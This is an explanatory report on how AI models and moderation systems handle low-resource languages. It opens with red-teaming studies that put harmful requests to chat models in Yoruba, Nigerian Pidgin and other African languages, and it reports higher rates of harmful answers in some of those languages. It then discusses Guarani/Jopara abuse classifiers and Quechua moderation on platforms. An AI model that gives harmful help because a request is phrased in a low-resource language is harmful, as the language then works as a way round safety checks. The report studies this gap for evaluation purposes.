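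Researchers can distinguish safe behavior from a failure to understand by having speakers of the language read a model's answers, without looking inside the model. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers did this in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The researchers put 400 harmful requests to six models in Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English. Two annotators per language judged separately whether an answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The results are based on a sample of 2,160 answers, or about 120 for each model in each language.

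| Model | Language | Understood | Refused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | English | 99% | 34% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 87% | 27% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 98% | 69% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 92% | 55% | 6% |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 98% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 50% | 47% | 18% |
| | Yoruba | 72% | 1% | 41% |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 55% | 37% | 23% |

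Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the requests in Yoruba and refused almost none, so although it had the lowest rate of harmful answers in that language, this does not show that it is safe. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% and gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, but its low rate does reflect safety, because it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half.

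The comprehension scores also have a weakness. According to the table, GPT-4o mini understood half of the English requests but 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. The English score is probably low because the model refused 47% of the English requests, and annotators can't easily tell from a short refusal whether the model understood. If so, the scores are most reliable for models that rarely refuse.

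*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in seven African languages, classifies each answer as "jailbroken" if it carried out the harmful request, "refused" if it declined, and "deflected" if it did neither, usually because the model seemed to have misunderstood the request. On average, the models refused 78.1% of harmful requests in English and 62.7% in the African languages. Deflected answers accounted for most of that difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%, while jailbroken answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Counting only jailbroken answers would have shown almost no difference between English and the African languages, and counting only refusals would have suggested far more harm than there was.

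The deflection label must cover evasive answers as well as failures to understand, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it presumably understood.

Akinode and colleagues also mixed English into some of the requests, as many speakers do. Deflected answers became less common, but harmful ones did not consistently increase. Although they studied African languages mixed with English, their finding is a reason to include Jopara, the mix of Guarani and Spanish, in any future Guarani test. A test in formal Guarani alone could exaggerate how often models fail to understand Paraguayans.

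Automated scoring would make such a test cheaper but much less reliable, because a model that struggles with a language is poor at scoring other models' answers in it. Akinode and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the answers and checked a sample of its labels against the majority view of three native speakers. The labels matched 80% of the time in Swahili, but only 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic.

*AfriGuard* (2026), another evaluation of African languages, is stricter. It gives a low safety rating to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or miss the point, and to unjustified refusals of harmless requests. This prevents a model from being rated safe because it failed to understand a request, but a low rating could then mean either that the model helps with dangerous requests or that it barely knows the language. Separate labels are more useful to developers, who need to know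 which problem to fix.

A low rate of harmful answers in a low-resource language does not always mean that the model failed to understand the requests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and settings in ten languages, none from the Americas. In 22 of the 61, the model was less safe in English than in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Javanese. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, xAI's chat model. The researchers checked Grok's safe answers for signs of incomprehension and found them in only 2.2%, far too few to explain the difference. However, another language model did this check, and Bengali and Javanese have far more text online than Guarani.

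### No newer test in Guarani

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, and Akinode and colleagues both found that the safety gap between English and African languages is narrower in newer models when requests are plainly worded. It is unknown whether the same is true of Guarani. Searches of English-language research found no refusal test from 2025 or 2026 in any Indigenous language of the Americas, although Spanish-language research may include one.

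*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and concluded that Indigenous languages of the Americas are largely absent from safety evaluation. The collection includes AmericasNLI, which covers such languages, but that benchmark tests sentence understanding rather than refusal of harmful requests. The review looked mainly at English-language publications and describes the field as of late 2025.

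The nearest recent result from the region is for Haitian Creole, which is not an Indigenous language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models that could either call an outside tool or answer directly. Across seven languages, only 2% of the models' direct answers to harmful requests were harmful. But the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B, refused in only 20% of these cases in Haitian Creole, and in 73% it misunderstood the request or could not reply in the language. Two larger models refused in about 97% of such cases.

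Vasselli and colleagues found that large models from 2025 could use the meaning of Guarani sentences, so current models probably give fewer unclear answers in it than GPT-4 did. The African studies show that better comprehension can lead to more refusals, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yoruba, or to more harmful answers, as with Qwen3 32B in Nigerian Pidgin. A new Guarani test would need to record whether the chat model itself refused or a separate guard model blocked the request, because a company can change either one without changing the other.

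## Detecting abuse in mixed Guarani and Spanish

When a chat model fails to understand a request in Guarani, its answer is often visibly useless. An abuse classifier, however, gives every post a score, and the score does not show whether the classifier could process the language. In Paraguay, a classifier also has to handle Jopara, the mix of Guarani and Spanish that people there usually use when they write to each other. Researchers have built two sets of labelled Jopara tweets, one of which covers offensive language.

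### How the two languages mix

Jopara writers may switch between Guarani and Spanish from one sentence to the next, and many switch within a sentence. *The ITML Submission to the IberLEF2023 Shared Task on Guarani-Spanish Code Switching* (Pugh and Tyers, 2023) gives the example *¿Mo'o opyta baño?* ("Where is the bathroom?"), in which the first two words are Guarani and the last is Spanish.

Guarani and Spanish mix most closely within single words. *On the logistical difficulties and findings of Jopara Sentiment Analysis* (Agüero-Torales, Vilares and López-Herrera, 2021) gives the example *aentende* ("I understand"), which joins the Guarani prefix *a-* ("I") to a form of the Spanish verb *entender*. The formal Guarani word is *ahechakuaa*, with the same prefix, and the Spanish word is *entiendo*, where the ending *-o* marks "I". A word list for either language is therefore likely to lack *aentende*.

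A single Guarani question can contain several words adapted from Spanish. *Multidimensional Affective Analysis for Low-resource Languages* (Agüero-Torales, López-Herrera and Vilares, 2023) gives the example *Ikatútapa reaprendé mbohapy páhina una órape?* ("Are you going to be able to learn three pages in an hour?"). *Páhina* is the Spanish *página* (page) in Guarani spelling, *órape* is *hora* (hour) with a Guarani ending, and *reaprendé* is *aprender* (to learn) with the Guarani prefix for "you". Formal Guarani has its own word for each.

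### What mixing does to a language identifier

Identifying Guarani is easy when the text is clean. Jauhiainen, Jauhiainen and Lindén (2023) report in *Tuning HeLI-OTS for Guarani-Spanish Code Switching Analysis* that their method had earlier reached over 99% precision and recall for Guarani on passages of at least 40 characters from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When they ran their standard identifier on the mixed tweets and news sentences of the 2023 competition, it labelled only 55.57% of the words and symbols correctly. Language mixing was only one cause of the errors. The program also had no category for names or mixed words, and it labelled the marker that replaced user names as Abkhazian, a language of the Caucasus.

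The program first looks up each whole word. If it finds no match in any language, it compares sequences of up to six letters. *Aentende* contains *entend*, which is common in Spanish, so the program would probably count the word as Spanish. It gives every word equal weight when classifying a longer text, so a sentence with Guarani grammar and mostly Spanish roots can be classified as Spanish.

Spanish also gets mixed into the Guarani training data. The program's Guarani training text contained the Spanish word *de* 1,842 times. Jauhiainen and colleagues deleted almost 12,000 Spanish words and names, about 8% of the text, and still found Spanish words that the program identified as Guarani. They describe an earlier experiment by other researchers, covering 1,629 languages, in which an identifier found all the Guarani text, but only 4% of the text it labeled "Guarani" was Guarani. Filtering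 raised that share to 44%, but the identifier then missed 8% of the Guarani text. Jauhiainen and colleagues attribute the errors to code-switching in the training text.

In the output inspected for a 2021 study, Twitter's own language identifier had labelled no tweets as Guarani, although some were entirely in Guarani. Any moderation tool that relied on those labels would have treated the Guarani tweets as if they were in another language.

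For the competition, Jauhiainen and colleagues added rules for mixed words. One rule matches a word that begins with *o-* ("he" or "she") and is unknown in every language, if the rest of the word is Spanish. Others match Guarani endings such as *-pe*. No rule covers the prefix *a-* ("I"), so the rules would catch a mixed word for "he suspends" but miss *aentende* ("I understand"). Anyone extending the list would have to add rules for every person, tense and negative form.

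### Collecting tweets in 2021

Agüero-Torales and colleagues (2021) wanted a set of tweets mostly in Guarani, labelled as positive, neutral or negative. They first searched Twitter for 5,100 Guarani dictionary words, 50 at a time for three hours each, and collected 2.1 million tweets. They kept the 5,300 that at least one of three language identifiers classified as Guarani, but a human reader found that only about 150 of these were mainly in Guarani. A second search, for 550 words and phrases common in Guarani web text, returned 7 million tweets, almost none of them usable.

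The searches failed partly because Guarani and Spanish share some words. *Mano* means "hand" in Spanish and "to die" in Guarani, and Paraguayans use *chipa*, the name of a traditional food, in both languages. Many other tweets were in Spanish with a Guarani word or two.

The researchers then downloaded more than 23,000 tweets from a few popular accounts that usually post in Guarani. The identifiers accepted 8,716, and removing near-duplicates left 3,948. Two native speakers of Guarani and Spanish labelled these and discarded those in other languages, leaving 3,491. The accounts mostly posted news, greetings and encouragement to use Guarani, so most of the tweets were neutral (2,728), with 349 positive and 414 negative. Agüero-Torales and colleagues report only "slight" agreement between the two annotators.

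The study compared neural networks with simple programs that count words. The neural networks included several versions of BERT, a type of language model much smaller and older than today's chat models. The score averages the accuracy on each of the three labels, so a program that labeled everything neutral would get 0.33.

| Model | All tweets | Balanced set of 1,526 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
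| Support vector machine (word counts) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Best neural network without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| mBERT (about 100 languages, not Guarani) | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| BETO (Spanish BERT) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the full set, counting words worked as well as mBERT. BETO did clearly better than both, although it had been trained only on Spanish before it was trained on the labelled tweets. The researchers attribute its better result partly to the Spanish words in the tweets. Even so, 0.64 is a modest score for a fairly easy task, and the annotators agreed so little that some of the apparent errors may have been matters of opinion.

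### Offensive tweets in the 2023 study

For their 2023 study, the same three researchers returned to keyword searches, using 763 Guarani words from the positive and negative tweets they already had. They collected 7.4 million tweets in six months. Filtering with the language identifiers and removing near-duplicates left 2,800. Two native speakers, a woman and a man aged between 27 and 35, confirmed that 2,364 of these were in Guarani or Jopara.

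The researchers made three overlapping datasets from these tweets, for emotion (1,571 tweets), humour (1,842) and offensive language (2,170). The single label "offensive" covered hate speech, profanity, inappropriate language, insults and threats. The annotators applied it to 349 tweets, or 16%. They labelled 12% of the tweets in Guarani alone as offensive, and 19% of those in Jopara.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

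κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.73 for offensive language, compared with 0.55 for emotion and 0.52 for humour. If each annotator labelled about 16% of tweets offensive, they would agree 73% of the time by chance (0.16² + 0.84²), and a kappa of 0.73 would mean they agreed on about 93% of tweets. That is good for this kind of work, but they would still have disagreed on about 160 tweets, which is a lot compared with the 349 offensive ones.

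Each model was trained on 1,388 tweets, 232 of them offensive, and tested on 434, 70 of them offensive. Some models were first trained on the Guarani Wikipedia and Wiktionary, about 800,000 words and word pieces in all, compared with around 3 billion for the Spanish and English versions of BERT. The table gives F1 for the offensive label, and its counts are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

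| Model | Offensive tweets caught (of 70) | Harmless tweets flagged (of 364) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network without pretraining | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| BETO | 48 | 27 | 0.66 |
| BETO with added Guarani | 39 | 18 | 0.61 |
| mBERT | 55 | 48 | 0.64 |
| mBERT with added Guarani | 41 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Guarani only, 2 layers | 41 | 22 | 0.62 |
| Guarani only, 12 layers | 47 | 29 | 0.64 |
| Guarani only, 24 layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

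The largest model, trained on Guarani for 32 days, labelled every tweet as harmless, which made it 84% accurate because 84% of the tweets were harmless. The two-layer model was trained for 10 days and had the best F1 scores for both humour (0.60) and emotion (0.67).

Agüero-Torales and colleagues conclude that models with some Guarani in their training consistently do best, but their results for offensive language are more mixed. With added Guarani text, both BETO and mBERT flagged fewer harmless tweets but also caught fewer offensive ones. This raised F1 for mBERT and lowered it for BETO. On the researchers' main measure, the average accuracy over the two labels, plain mBERT scored highest at 0.83, while mBERT with added Guarani scored 0.78.

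Which model is better depends on what happens to flagged tweets. If the platform deletes them automatically, the model with 10 wrong flags is much better than plain mBERT, which had 48. If a Guarani-speaking moderator reads them first, plain mBERT may be the better choice, since it missed 15 offensive tweets and the other model missed 29.

### What 70 offensive tweets can establish

The dataset shows that two readers of Paraguayan languages can largely agree on what is offensive, and that a model trained on a single graphics card can learn much of their judgement from a few hundred examples. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to do this in Guarani.

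The test set is too small to rank the better models. BETO scored an F1 of 0.66 and mBERT with added Guarani scored 0.68, but the test included only 70 abusive tweets. BETO caught 48 of them, or 69%, and its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 78%. mBERT with added Guarani caught 41, or 59%, with a plausible range of 47% to 69%.

The 16% figure is not an estimate of how much Guarani on Twitter is offensive, because the researchers searched for emotionally loaded words. Where offensive comments are rarer than in the test, a larger share of a classifier's flags will be wrong. On a platform with 10,000 Guarani comments, of which 100 are offensive, mBERT with added Guarani would catch about 59 of the offensive comments and wrongly flag about 270 of the 9,900 harmless ones, at the rates in the test. More than four in five flags would be wrong, compared with one in five in the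 test.

The single label also hides which kinds of abuse a model misses. A model could reach its F1 score by recognising swear words while missing every threat. The two annotators were close in age and may have missed insults that older or rural speakers would notice. The initial filters removed tweets with too much Spanish, so the test barely measures performance on Jopara that is heavier in Spanish.

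The study does not publish separate scores for Guarani and Jopara, so the effect of mixing on abuse detection is unmeasured. The test set probably contains only about 22 offensive tweets in unmixed Guarani, too few for a useful comparison even if the scores were published.

### The GUA-SPA competition

GUA-SPA, the 2023 competition on mixed Guarani and Spanish text, tested skills that an abuse classifier needs. Teams had to label the language of each word and decide how each stretch of Spanish fitted into its sentence. They also had to find the names of people, places and organisations, which matters for detecting abuse because an insult is usually aimed at someone.

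The data has two labels for stretches of Spanish. A "change in code" is a stretch where the writer switches to Spanish grammar as well as Spanish words. An "unadapted loan" keeps its Spanish spelling inside a Guarani sentence. One news sentence contains *investigación ámbito penal*, roughly "criminal investigation", without the small words that Spanish grammar would require between the nouns.

| Task (F1) | Simple baseline | A Coruña | Indiana |
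|---|---|---|---|
| Language of each word | 0.733 | 0.850 | 0.938 |
| Names | 0.495 | 0.415 | 0.703 |
| Role of Spanish stretches | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.384 |

Chiruzzo and colleagues counted a name or a stretch of Spanish as correct only if the system found its exact beginning and end, which lowers these scores. But under the same rule, the annotators reached 0.76 on the Spanish stretches, about twice the best system's score.

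The team from A Coruña used a translation model with 600 million parameters that had already been trained on Guarani, but it scored below the baseline on two tasks. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) report in *LyS A Coruña at GUA-SPA@IberLEF2023* that their models learned the training sentences easily but did badly on new ones, and suspect that the models were too large for 1,140 examples. The winning team, Pugh and Tyers, started from mBERT, which had not been trained on Guarani. It scored 0.935 on the first task without any extra text and 0.938 after further training on the Guarani Wikipedia. They also tried a model trained on ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Guarani, which did slightly worse than plain mBERT on all three tasks. Pugh and Tyers suspect that the ten languages have too little in common, and too little text each, for training on them together to help.

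### Language models as annotators

Because labels from speakers are scarce, two groups of researchers with several members in common tried in 2025 to have GPT-4.1 label the GUA-SPA sentences instead.

Kellert, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Switch*, asked GPT-4.1 to identify every word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of link between them. The model got 59.9% of the links right in Spanish-Guarani text and 76.3% in Spanish-English when compared with analyses experts had made by hand. The scores rose to 77.4% and 95.3% when reviewers instead corrected the model's own output and accepted reasonable alternatives. The 77.4% figure for Guarani is uncertain because another set of results in the paper gives 59.9% even after expert revision.

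Native speakers often objected that the model had treated a complex Guarani word as one unit. For example, they wanted to split *noñeguahëi* ("not come") into a negation and a verb. This kind of error is serious in moderation because "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you" may differ only in the part of a word that marks negation.

GPT-4.1 did better on broad questions. *Modeling Topics and Sociolinguistic Variation in Code-Switched Discourse* (Tyagi, Licona Guevara and Kellert, 2025) used it to label 866 mixed sentences by formality, genre and topic. Bilingual linguists checked 30 of the sentences and accepted 94.17% of the labels, or 113 of 120. The check was lenient because the linguists judged whether the model's labels were plausible instead of choosing their own first.

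Sentences with more Guarani tended to be government announcements and other official text, while those with more Spanish tended to be jokes, rants, personal remarks and replies to other users. Tyagi and colleagues interpret this as a division between formal Guarani and informal Spanish in Paraguay. The pattern may be due in large part to the mix of news articles and tweets in the data.

Neither group asked GPT-4.1 whether a sentence was abusive. Identifying a tweet as an informal rant does not establish whether it threatens anyone, and the grammar results suggest that the model would make more mistakes identifying threats than rants. It could still help human annotators work faster by picking out the rants for them to read.

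### Is it enough to treat Jopara as Spanish?

A platform could reasonably send Jopara to its Spanish tools, which would avoid most of these difficulties. BETO, the Spanish model, beat every other model in the 2021 study and came close to the best F1 for offensive language in 2023. Spanish classifiers and Spanish-speaking moderators already exist, and if rants and jokes do tend to use more Spanish, much of the abuse will contain Spanish words.

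Mixed words can be easier for a Spanish model to process than pure Guarani ones. BETO splits *doctorpe* ("to the doctor") into *doctor* and the Guarani ending *-pe*, as a speaker would. It breaks the formal Guarani equivalent, *pohanohárape*, into six fragments, none of which means anything like "doctor".

But in both studies, BETO achieved those scores after researchers trained it on Jopara tweets that native speakers had labelled. Neither study tested a classifier trained only on Spanish insults, as a platform's Spanish classifier would be. The results support using a Spanish model as a starting point for a Jopara classifier, but they don't show that developers can skip the Jopara labels.

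A classifier that recognises only the Spanish in mixed text is likely to make several kinds of error. It would miss an insult made only of Guarani words. It could mistake a death wish containing *mano* ("die" in Guarani, "hand" in Spanish) for a remark about a hand. Negation is a particular danger because Guarani wraps it around the verb. In *nda studiáiha* ("don't study"), the root is Spanish, but the parts that negate it are Guarani. A classifier that picked up only the root could delete someone's promise *not* to hit a person. It could also remove news in Guarani by mistake, because such news borrows Spanish terms for crimes and investigations while the verbs that show who did what stay in Guarani.

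Classifiers may also mistake jokes in Jopara for abuse. In the 2023 data, 35% of the Jopara tweets were humorous, twice the share among tweets in Guarani alone. Jopara tweets were also more often offensive, so a classifier trained on such data might learn to treat mixing the two languages as a sign of abuse and flag people for joking in their everyday language.

Treating Jopara as Spanish is defensible as a stopgap for posts that are mostly Spanish, but it is a poor policy for the rest. A better approach would be to train a Spanish or multilingual model on labelled Jopara and send doubtful posts to moderators who read both languages. Developers should test the model separately on Guarani, on lightly mixed text and on words that combine the two languages, such as *aentende*, with several hundred offensive examples of each. The same test would be useful for comments that mix Quechua and Spanish.

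## How large platforms moderate Quechua

The evidence on Quechua concerns the platforms' own moderation, whereas the Guarani studies tested classifiers built by researchers. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Hiperderecho, a Peruvian digital rights organisation, gathered it between November 2024 and March 2025 from people who post on the platforms and people who have worked for them. *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025) covers Central Quechua, Southern Quechua and Kichwa. Elswah and colleagues compare the results with those for Tamil, Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, and *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) uses the same data to study abuse of women. The project examined no other Indigenous language, so its findings may not apply to Guarani, Nahuatl or the Mayan languages.

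### Who took part

The survey had 161 respondents, all Quechua speakers who used social media at least several times a week. Of these, 73 lived in Peru, 53 in Ecuador, 18 in Bolivia and one in the United States. The other 16 lived elsewhere, or their country was unknown. Respondents could answer in Spanish or in any of three varieties of Quechua.

The survey used a convenience sample, made up of people the organisers could reach rather than speakers drawn at random. Of the respondents, 85% had a university degree, far more than among Quechua speakers in general, and only ten were under 25. People who hear about a survey through a digital rights organisation probably think about censorship more than most. The percentages therefore describe only these 161 people. With 18 respondents, the Bolivian group is too small for meaningful comparisons between countries.

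Thakur also interviewed 15 people, nine men and six women, including Quechua content creators, language activists, academics, moderators and company staff. Hiperderecho recruited them by snowball sampling, in which the first participants suggest others, so some may know each other and share views. Fourteen interviews were in Spanish and one was in English, which excluded anyone who speaks only Quechua.

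Testimony from former moderators deserves more weight than testimony from creators whose posts disappeared. Former moderators know at first hand how their employers organised the work, which outsiders cannot observe, while creators usually have to guess why a post was removed.

### From an English rule to a Quechua post

Meta, X and YouTube generally apply one set of rules to users everywhere. According to the interviews, staff wrote those rules in English, the company translated them into Spanish, and moderators then tried to adapt the Spanish text to Quechua. One interviewee said there were as many as 18 separate Spanish policies.

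A former moderator told Thakur that in the last stage, the company asked her team to translate specific terms, but Quechua often had no matching word. The team then had to write a report explaining why a Quechua expression was similar to a violation in Spanish and should be treated the same way. Moderators had little power to change the rules, even when they knew the language better than anyone else involved.

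Translation can go wrong even in languages with far more professional translators than Quechua. Internews' *Wait Who is Timothy McVeigh* (2023) describes a platform rule against "calls" to violence whose Arabic version banned violent telephone calls. A rule for Quechua is translated twice, the second time by people whose job is to review posts.

Most of these moderators did not work for the platforms directly. Elswah and colleagues identify Teleperformance and Majorel, which Teleperformance later bought, as two outsourcing companies that operated in Peru and handled Quechua. Both had Meta and TikTok as clients. Moderators hired for Quechua also reviewed Spanish posts from across South America. One major platform, which the study does not name, brought in speakers of Indigenous languages only a few years ago. The researchers could not establish who had handled Quechua posts before then, or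 how.

Moderators in the wider study reported getting about two weeks of training and reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item, which is very little time to understand an unfamiliar variety of Quechua, let alone explain in writing why a phrase is hateful.

A representative of one social media company said that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, so some posts may never reach a person who reads Quechua. Companies have also begun to use automated systems, including large language models, for both languages. This surprised many of the linguists and developers whom Elswah and colleagues consulted, because they did not think the technology was ready for Quechua.

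A translator can drop an insult or turn a harmless idiom into one, and a reviewer who sees only the Spanish text cannot detect either mistake. The study does not measure how often such mistakes happen, but an experiment could. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed problematic Mandarin posts to Mandarin speakers and translated versions to English speakers. The same design would work with Quechua posts and Spanish-speaking reviewers.

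### Phrases, word lists and varieties

The same former moderator said that hate in Indigenous languages always takes the form of a phrase or concept, while the company looked for single words. For example, one commenter in Thakur's later analysis told a Quechua-speaking woman that she was talking nonsense "with a dog's mouth", a phrase meaning that she is not credible.

Neither "dog" nor "mouth" is offensive by itself, but a filter that banned neither word would miss the insult that combines them. Banning *simi*, the Southern Quechua word for mouth, would flag people for mentioning the language they speak, because *simi* also means "language" and is part of Quechua's own name, Runa Simi.

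Listing the whole phrase helps only a little, because its endings and spelling vary. In Ecuador, for example, "mouth" is *shimi*.

Hate speech in Quechua often, though probably not always, depends on a phrase rather than a single word, so word lists can miss it. The same is often true in Spanish and English, but platforms have many more moderators and labelled examples in those languages to catch what the lists miss.

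Elswah and colleagues found that some major companies rely on a few Quechua speakers to moderate the whole language family. A few moderators may not cover its main branches. If a company hires five who all speak Southern Quechua, it has nobody for Central Quechua, and a moderator from Cusco, in the Southern area, may have to guess what an insult written in Ancash, in the Central area, means.

Hiring people who know a standard form of Quechua would not fully solve the problem. In Global Voices' *‘I don't want to folklorize Quechua,’ says Bolivian TikToker* (2025), a creator named Wilfredo criticises public policies that recognise only one "normalized" Bolivian Quechua, which is more academic than everyday speech. People usually insult each other in everyday speech, so moderators who know only the standard form could miss abuse. It would be better for platforms to record which varieties each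 moderator understands and assign posts accordingly, although their language identifiers would first have to distinguish the varieties.

### Abusive posts left online

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues of several instances in which harmful Quechua posts stayed up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent, which left no clear violation to act on. This is the best evidence of under-protection, since the moderators handled these posts themselves and knew why they stayed up.

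Creators also described this gap. One woman told Thakur that the platforms already controlled certain words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua. She had received sexualised comments in Quechua and tried to block them by adding specific words to her own comment filter. She had to read the abuse to build that filter, which has the same weakness as a platform's word list.

Some users posted in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. They could not know that the platform would have removed the Spanish version, but they had noticed a difference in moderation. Weak moderation gave them more room for political speech, but it also let others abuse them more easily.

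Better moderation of Quechua would not stop all of this abuse. One male creator said the aggressive comments he saw were in Spanish, and other interviewees reported insults from Spanish speakers who called Quechua a dying language. Moderation in Spanish also has gaps. *Facebook's Search Interventions* found that people searching Facebook in Spanish could reach violent and sexually explicit content far more easily than people searching in English, and rarely saw the warnings and offers of help that English searches triggered. When an abusive comment about a Quechua speaker stays up, the platform may have failed to understand it, or it may tolerate such comments.

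In the survey, 77% of the Quechua respondents were worried about hate speech and 71% about misinformation. Women worried more about hate speech than men did, with median answers of 5 and 4 on a five-point scale. Thakur also analysed 86 answers in which people described posts they had reported to a platform. Sexual content or harassment came up in 27.5% of the women's answers and 4.5% of the men's (consistent with 11 of 40 women and 2 of 44 men). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the answers don't show how many of the posts were in Quechua.

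### Posts removed or restricted

Of the 161 Quechua respondents, 68 (42%) said that a platform had removed or restricted something they had posted. About 69% were worried about removals, and 66% feared that social media companies would silence them. The share reporting removals or restrictions was 58% among Tamil respondents, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic respondents and 22% among Kiswahili respondents. All four languages are low-resource, so a shortage of data cannot by itself explain these differences.

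The 42% is a share of people, not posts, so it is not an error rate. If 100 users each post 300 times and 42 of them lose one post, the platform has removed 42 of 30,000 posts, or 0.14%, and some of those removals may have been correct. But platforms can also restrict a post by showing it to fewer people without telling its author, so some respondents may have lost readers without noticing.

The survey also does not establish that Quechua was the cause of the removals. Some respondents posted only in Spanish, and the published results do not separate their removals from those of people who posted in Quechua. A platform may take down a video for its images or music, whatever the language.

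When the survey asked the 68 people why they thought it had happened, 22 chose "political reasons", the most common answer. Several interviewees said that platforms had removed their posts about Quechua people's rights and related political issues. The respondents were giving their beliefs about the platforms' motives and had no access to the platforms' records. An imprecise filter that reacts to words about violence or ethnicity could remove the same posts without anyone intending to censor them.

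Users describe Quechua as largely unmoderated but also report many removals. Both can be true, because moderation systems that handle a language poorly both miss harmful posts and remove harmless ones. Alternatively, most of the removed posts may have been in Spanish. A follow-up survey could settle much of this by asking which language each person's last removed post was in.

To measure its actual error rates, a platform would have to audit random samples of the Quechua posts it removed and those it left up. Speakers of each variety would judge the posts without knowing the platform's decisions. The removed posts would give the platform's precision, and both samples together, weighted by the total number of posts removed and left up, would give an estimate of its recall. Outsiders can do only part of this audit because they can't see the removed posts.

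Despite these complaints, 55% of the Quechua respondents said they trusted social media platforms with their content, the highest share among the four languages. Since 69% worried about removals, at least 24% must have both trusted the platforms and worried. Elswah and colleagues suggest that people who post only in Spanish may have had better experiences. Another possible explanation is that Quechua speakers value having an audience on social media, which they long lacked on radio and television, even where moderation is poor.

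### One set of rules for everyone

Company representatives gave Elswah and colleagues several reasons for using the same rules everywhere. A platform with billions of posts can apply one rulebook more easily than dozens. Two people who post about the same event from different countries receive the same treatment. A company with uniform rules can also tell an authoritarian government that it makes no exceptions, although Elswah and colleagues note that nobody has established how well this works. Moderators said one set of rules was easier to learn, and company staff can correct a mistake once for all countries.

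The main objection to applying the same rules to everyone is that many of them derive from American law and norms, and the people who wrote them chose examples they knew. As a result, the rules protected some people less than others. Tamil users, for example, said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American rules did not list caste as a protected characteristic.

Meta kept its detailed guidance for reviewers only in English. The company said this was to "ensure standardized global enforcement", according to a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The decision is held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. But reviewers who understand the guidance to different degrees will not apply it in the same way. In the case before the Board, reviewers had wrongly treated derogatory words as hate speech when the writer was reclaiming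 them, and the Board suspected that the guidance was insufficient.

Rules tailored to each region can silence people who want to challenge local customs. In the Arab world, TikTok allowed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from Tunisia and removed it if it came from a Gulf country. Moderators admitted that they forgot which interpretation applied where. In the Andes, regional rules could give governments more influence over posts about Indigenous rights, which Quechua users say are among the posts they already lose.

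A platform can keep one worldwide rule against degrading people for their ethnicity and still have Quechua speakers write the examples, word lists and instructions for applying it in Quechua. This would preserve most of what companies want from uniform rules, and moderators would not have to prove that each insult resembles a Spanish one. But the company would have to pay speakers of several Quechua varieties to write this material and keep it up to date.

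Thakur argues that people whom society already treats unequally need greater protection, and that equal treatment by a platform leaves them worse off. He proposes that companies invest more in protecting Quechua speakers, especially women creators, and consult their communities. Many users said that social media companies had never approached their communities, and the researchers heard this most often about Quechua. Companies could invest and consult more while keeping uniform rules, but not if they set a lower threshold for removing comments aimed at Quechua speakers. A lower threshold could also increase over-removal if the same moderators and software applied it.

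### Meta's move to AI moderation

The interviews and survey ended in March 2025, and at least one of the platforms has since changed how it moderates content. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would gradually hand more moderation to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). It said that the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could adapt to regional slang and code words. By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats (*Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, The News International, 2026).

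Meta's announcement does not mention Quechua, and the 98% figure does not show whether the systems cover it. Many Quechua speakers also speak Spanish, so Meta could count them among the 98% without covering Quechua. Even a count by first language could leave Quechua out, because the other 2% of people online amount to more than 100 million, about ten times the number of Quechua speakers.

AI could still improve on the moderation Quechua speakers have had, because a model that understands part of a comment may do better than a Spanish-speaking moderator who understands none of it. Vasselli and colleagues found that large models from 2025 used the meaning of sentences in Ayacucho Quechua, and most comments are short. But da Silva and Eicher found that newer models still had great trouble with longer texts in the same variety. Neither study tested insults, slang or Central Quechua.

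In a fuller account, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system with the company's most experienced reviewers and to deploy it only when it consistently does better than current methods. For Quechua, that standard could be easy to meet, given what the moderators said about current methods. The comparison also depends on how well the reviewers know Quechua. If they cannot read a post from Ancash, a system can agree with them and still be wrong. The account gives no results by language.

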